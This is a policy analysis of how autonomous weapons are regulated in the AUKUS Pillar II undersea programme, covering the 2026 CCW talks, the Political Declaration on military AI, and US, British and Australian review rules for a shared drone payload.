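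Nine of those 21 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, then joined the September statement. So a government could insist on the CCW as the forum and still be ready to negotiate there. Australia and Britain held back from negotiations. In November 2025 the group, by then 44 states, submitted its statement as a working paper, and Byrne reports that Australia did not endorse that either.

Australia's *Working paper* (2025), from the same month, condemned "obstructionist tactics" that had cut the CCW's annual meeting to one day. The government promised to do its utmost for a successful GGE outcome but did not call for a treaty or negotiations.

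### The talks in 2026

The GGE began its last session under its old mandate on 31 August. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions.

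In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol that would legally bind the states that joined it. Negotiators would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting. The proposal contained no specific bans, but the talks would build on the GGE's elements.

The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it weakened:

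- Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what one was.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but the legal status of the outcome was now open.
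- By 3:30, after Russian objections, both of those were gone.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any state can block the draft, and the result could be a treaty or a voluntary document. The chair, Julien Thöni, said the work would take place over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The partners expect to start delivering undersea payloads in 2027, so the first ones could enter service before any instrument exists.

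Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Løvold does not mention Australia or Britain, so among the AUKUS partners there is evidence only against the United States for the accusation of blocking a treaty in November. The crucial meetings were closed, however, so the omission does not prove that Australia and Britain helped the majority.

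Campaigners use several totals to show how isolated the opponents are. They measure different things:

- **76 states** had said by 4 September 2026 that the GGE's text was a fit basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 70 CCW members among them, a majority of the membership. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument. Their statements also referred to versions of the text from before the final September changes.
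- **98 states** supported a legally binding instrument at the midpoint of the Review Conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
- **130 states** have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since Automated Decision Research began monitoring. That is the broadest measure, and it does not show that all 130 pressed for one in November.

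The treaty has wide support on any of these counts. Many of the other states have not declared a position, so they cannot be counted as opponents.

### Does existing law already do the job?

Australia, the United States and Russia are among the countries that consider existing law sufficient, according to *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*, an article in *The Australian*. They argue that international humanitarian law already covers weapons not yet invented. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell a warship from a ferry breaks the law, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. A special treaty might add little, or define the technology in terms that soon became outdated.

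The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes IHL worldwide, disagrees and wants new rules. The existing treaties do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it. For example, a commander might let a drone attack any vessel with a certain sound signature inside a marked area for two weeks. Two governments could disagree about whether this is lawful while both saying they follow IHL. One might say that the commander made the necessary legal judgement at the start, while the other might want a new judgement before each attack, because a civilian ship with similar engines could sail into the area.

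That disagreement would matter more in Pillar II than in a purely national programme, because the partners plan to fit one another's payloads to their vehicles. Their treaty obligations also differ. Australia and Britain are parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out many of the rules on attacks. The United States is not, though it accepts some of the rules as customary international law.

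McNabb reports that in 2021 the Australian Department of Defence also called a ban or new legal framework "premature, as there is a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology". The argument about poor understanding is weaker now that the GGE has agreed on a text. There is still no consensus, partly because a few governments, including the US government, refuse to join one. The department added that autonomous weapons might save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage. This could be true of some of them, and SafeGround's proposed treaty would allow autonomous weapons under human control.

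Some supporters of military autonomy doubt that UN agreements will restrain the worst offenders. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* argues that non-binding UN resolutions will do little to dissuade authoritarian states from misusing autonomous weapons. A treaty would have a similar weakness if those states stayed out of it. But the AUKUS partners could adopt a common rule for their own joint projects without Russian or Chinese consent. That rule would answer Byrne's concern about differing interpretations, though not her wish for a treaty.

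### The human in the loop under water

Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, questions the demand for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. He told *The Australian* that this requires a reliable communications link, and that with one "you might just as well use a remotely piloted system". He also doubts that anyone knows how much a human in the loop would change outcomes. Operators tend to favour a machine's suggestions (known as automation bias).

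Baker's point about links applies especially to undersea drones, which operators often cannot communicate with. Baird Maritime's *AUKUS Pillar Two lunges for an operational capability underwater* describes a partial solution, in which surface vessels relay messages to the drones below. But the relay vessel has to stay close enough to the drone, and an enemy can jam it, sink it or use it to find the drone.

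If the link fails, the drone can either hold its fire, which makes it less useful, or attack under instructions a commander gave earlier. The Strategist's *Taking robots and AI to war at sea* favours people "on the loop", with small teams supervising many vessels, but this supervision also depends on communications.

Baker's objection is strong against a rule that a person must approve every shot. It is weaker against a general requirement for human control, because people can exercise some of that control before launch by limiting the area, duration and types of target. Baker says that the commander or operator decides what is ethically acceptable, and that the question is whether the weapon can act accordingly. SafeGround would go further and ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict or understand. The disagreement is over how long before an attack a person can make the decision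 and still be said to control it.

### Three ways to be inconsistent

There is no good evidence that the partners are breaking the law, if that is what critics mean by calling them inconsistent. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, the General Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and jointly developing a strike payload is legal in itself. A particular weapon could still be unlawful, for example if its users could not direct it at a military target, but nothing public shows that Pillar II has produced one.

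The charge can also mean that the partners are betraying their own principles, and Australia is the most open to this criticism. In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* on 26 September 2025, Australian foreign minister Penny Wong said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" and that countries must together "set the rules and establish the norms".

Nothing Pillar II has publicly tested breaks Wong's principle, because no one has shown that a machine made the decision to attack. Refusing a treaty does not strictly contradict her either, since rules and norms can be voluntary. But her word "never" allows no exceptions, and Twyford, who expressed much the same view in 2021, concluded that New Zealand should support a binding ban. Wong's government has not drawn that conclusion, and Byrne says it has not acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons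 that target people are unacceptable.

If Australia ever allowed one of its vehicles to attack a crewed ship without a person's approval, the government would have to explain how that was consistent with Wong's words. It might argue that the commander who set the limits had made the decision. The American standard of "appropriate" human judgement is flexible enough to avoid this problem.

The third meaning concerns conduct in the talks. The United States opposes binding rules and has voted and negotiated fairly consistently with that position. The criticism fits Australia and Britain better, because they told other countries that the CCW was the best place to make progress, then declined to join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate there. They may have thought the text was not ready, or hoped to keep the United States in the talks. Still, nine countries that had signed the same statement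 in May were willing to go ahead.

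## Whether voluntary rules on military AI reach Pillar II

The CCW talks are unlikely to produce an instrument before 2028. Until then, the only rules on Pillar II's AI, apart from international humanitarian law, are those the three governments set for themselves. The broadest is a political declaration that all three have endorsed.

### The Political Declaration

The US State Department launched the Declaration at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, calling it a series of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. A revised version followed in November, when Vergun counted 47 endorsing states in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, including Australia and Britain but not China.

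The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. These matter most for Pillar II:

- **Legal review:** states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure their forces will use military AI lawfully.
- **Senior oversight:** senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons.
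- **Testing:** engineers should test a system for its defined uses throughout its life. If it keeps learning or updating, they should check that its critical safety features still work.
- **Training:** people who use a system or approve its use should understand its limits well enough not to accept its suggestions automatically.
- **Safeguards:** forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

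The other measures deal with adopting the principles, bias, care by personnel, record-keeping and clearly defined uses.

The Declaration covers more of Pillar II than a treaty on autonomous weapons would, because it applies to military AI in general. It includes the sonar algorithms on the P-8A and the models that tracked tanks at Upavon, whether or not they count as weapons. It would not cover a payload without AI.

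The declaration offers less on human control. The February 2023 version mentioned "appropriate levels of human judgment" and asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version omits both passages but keeps a line saying that forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander who sends out a drone with orders to attack any submarine in a marked area is arguably still part of that chain.

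The Declaration is not binding. Endorsing states say they will carry out the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so, but each government decides what is appropriate. No outside body checks whether states comply, and a state that ignores the text faces no penalty.

### Whether Washington still supports it

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but there is no clear evidence that it still backs the Declaration. Its main order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention the Declaration. Trump issued the order on 5 June, rescinding the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and blaming earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy".

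The order still includes some of the Declaration's content. It requires agencies to test their AI systems and make sure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the Declaration's measure on safeguards.

American conduct suggests a loss of interest in voluntary rules. The Hague meeting was the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. More than 50 countries endorsed its closing document, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026). The United States endorsed both documents, while China endorsed only the first. Neither country endorsed the document from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

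That document, "Pathways to Action", had 35 signatories when the summit closed. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page now lists 45, including Australia and the United Kingdom.

The American refusal may have had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites attendees who said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by a *Beijing Daily* reporter, who attributed the refusal to American strategic concerns about "binding international rules". But the declaration was voluntary, and China did not sign it either, although its delegation promised to contribute to global governance of military AI.

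The American position at the UN has changed more clearly. In 2024 the United States supported the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later the United States opposed the follow-up resolution, which Australia co-sponsored. Britain did not oppose it. China took part in the resulting exchanges in June 2026.

### The national rules

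A voluntary declaration has practical effect only if each government has its own rules to carry it out. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes between several checks in the American rules. Lawyers review whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, which Pentagon policy has required since 1974. Senior officials review whether an autonomous weapon meets departmental policy, before development and again before fielding. Testers establish what the weapon can do.

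The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the senior review for autonomous weapons that do not meet specific exemptions, as the department explained when it released the current version. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt.

The directive's phrase "human judgment" is also looser than it may sound. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it does not require a human in the loop. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously".

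Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the existing reviews as current. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The order also calls for an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Britain and Australia could therefore build a payload to suit one version of the directive and find that the American rules had changed before delivery.

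US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire against allied as well as American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons in their territory or moves them through it. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this does not make them law.

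Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, not only to autonomous weapons. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and manage safety throughout a system's life. A separate policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

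In a 2019 paper to the GGE, the Australian government described its approach as a "System of Control". Checks begin with design and legal review, continue through testing and training, and end with the orders that govern a particular use. Human control does not have to depend on any single check. The paper describes how the checks fit together but does not itself set the rules. Outsiders can learn less from it than from the American directive about who must approve an autonomous weapon.

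Legal review of new weapons has a firmer basis in Australia and Britain than in the United States. Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The United States is not a party, so a later administration could change its review policy without breaking the treaty.

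### A payload that passes through three countries

Suppose a British company builds a payload for an underwater drone that recognises ships by their sound and can launch a small torpedo. American engineers retrain the recognition software on new recordings, and the Australian navy then fits the payload to one of its own vehicles. The partners' plan for interchangeable payloads makes something like this possible.

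| Measure | Who would do it | Would retraining call for a new check? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal review** | Britain as developer, Australia as the country adopting the weapon | Probably, if the weapon's targets or reliability changed | The duty to review, but normally not the findings |
| **Senior oversight** | British officials during development, Australian officials before fielding; the American role is unclear | The US directive calls for a new review after substantial changes to an autonomous weapon | General policies, but no joint AUKUS procedure |
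| **Testing** | Each country at its own stage | Yes, under the Declaration and the US directive | Some trials, but few results |
| **Training** | The Australian navy | It should, if the software now makes different mistakes | Little about particular systems |
| **Safeguards** | British designers and Australian operators | Yes, to check that the safeguards still work | Nothing specific to the project's payloads |

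Retraining the software after the British legal review might make it better at recognising a frigate but worse at telling it from a ferry with similar engines. The British lawyers would have reviewed the earlier version. Australia could use their findings as evidence, but it would still have to reach its own conclusion about the weapon it was adopting.

International law does not specify how large a software change must be to require a new legal review. Reviewing every small update would be impractical. Lawyers could instead approve limits, such as a maximum rate at which the software may mistake civilian ships for warships. The approval would lapse if a new version failed an agreed test. This approach would work only if the test recordings resembled conditions in the waters where the navy meant to use the drone.

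Testing may also be too slow, as Mako warned. Wood and Hamilton add that even small changes to the training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting at the end.

For this payload, an Australian adviser would need the British design records and the American training data. The Declaration would not guarantee access to either, because its record-keeping measure says only that a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit that state's systems. The partners have relaxed some export controls for one another, but a government can still withhold classified recordings.

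It is also unclear whether the American directive would require senior review of the payload. If an Australian operator approved every shot, the payload would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt. If it chose its own targets, the Pentagon would have to decide whether retraining a British weapon for Australian use counted as developing an autonomous weapon. The partners might not classify the payload the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories of autonomy, which can cause dangerous oversights in deployment.

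The answers change if the US Navy fields the payload. Trump's order directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system American forces depend on without the US government's knowledge and approval. The British manufacturer therefore could not send an update to the American fleet without that approval. The order does not cover changes made by an allied government.

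Switching the payload off would be difficult in any navy, because the operators might have no contact with the drone. Engineers could build in a timer that disarms the torpedo or a boundary outside which it cannot fire. They could also keep these safeguards separate from the recognition software, so that retraining the software could not alter them. A timer would be much easier to test than a model's classification of every ship it might detect by sound.

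Much of this cannot be checked from outside. The partners may already have a secret agreement on who reviews shared software. Test results, legal findings and operators' orders are also likely to be secret. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for "any particular weapon system" (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

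There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a navy published how often its software mistakes a warship for a ferry, an enemy could try to make its own warships sound like ferries. But the three governments could say who reviews a shared payload and what kind of update triggers another review without revealing such weaknesses.

### Whether voluntary rules help or get in the way

Supporters present the Declaration as practical help. The organisers' description of a UN side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, on UN Web TV calls the Declaration "ten concrete measures" and offers expert exchanges, shared best practices and training to states that want to carry them out. Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service describes the American aim as building "strong norms".

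The payload example supports part of their case. If the three countries agreed on test methods and records, Australian officials could judge an American update more quickly and would be less likely to miss a fault. Governments can also revise a voluntary standard faster than a treaty, which is useful when the software changes every few months.

Critics of this approach, including the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argue that talk of "responsible" use makes military AI look acceptable and takes the place of binding limits. Stop Killer Robots calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force", which a voluntary declaration cannot create.

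The Declaration's wording gives some support to the first part of the objection. Its opening paragraph says that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". None of its ten measures bans a particular kind of weapon, so a government could follow all of them and still deploy a drone that chooses its own targets. Supporters can reply that IHL already prohibits unlawful weapons and that the Declaration requires compliance with it. That reply will not satisfy people who think some lawful weapons should also be banned.

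There is less evidence that voluntary rules replace binding ones. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the document from the Spanish summit, and eight months later they were among the seven states that proposed negotiating a binding protocol, so for them the two approaches were compatible. The United States has recently rejected both. It opposed a treaty well before it launched the Declaration, so the Declaration cannot have caused that opposition.

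Australia and Britain fit the critics' description better. They endorsed the Declaration and the Spanish document but held back when other states were ready to negotiate a treaty. They can cite the voluntary texts when campaigners accuse them of doing nothing. But both governments say existing law is adequate, and they might have held back even without any declaration.

RSIS says that another REAIM summit is not certain, and that any future one must do more than produce outcome documents. For Pillar II, a published procedure for reviewing shared software would be the more useful next step. The partners could adopt one without another summit, and outsiders could use it to judge whether the partners are carrying out the Declaration.
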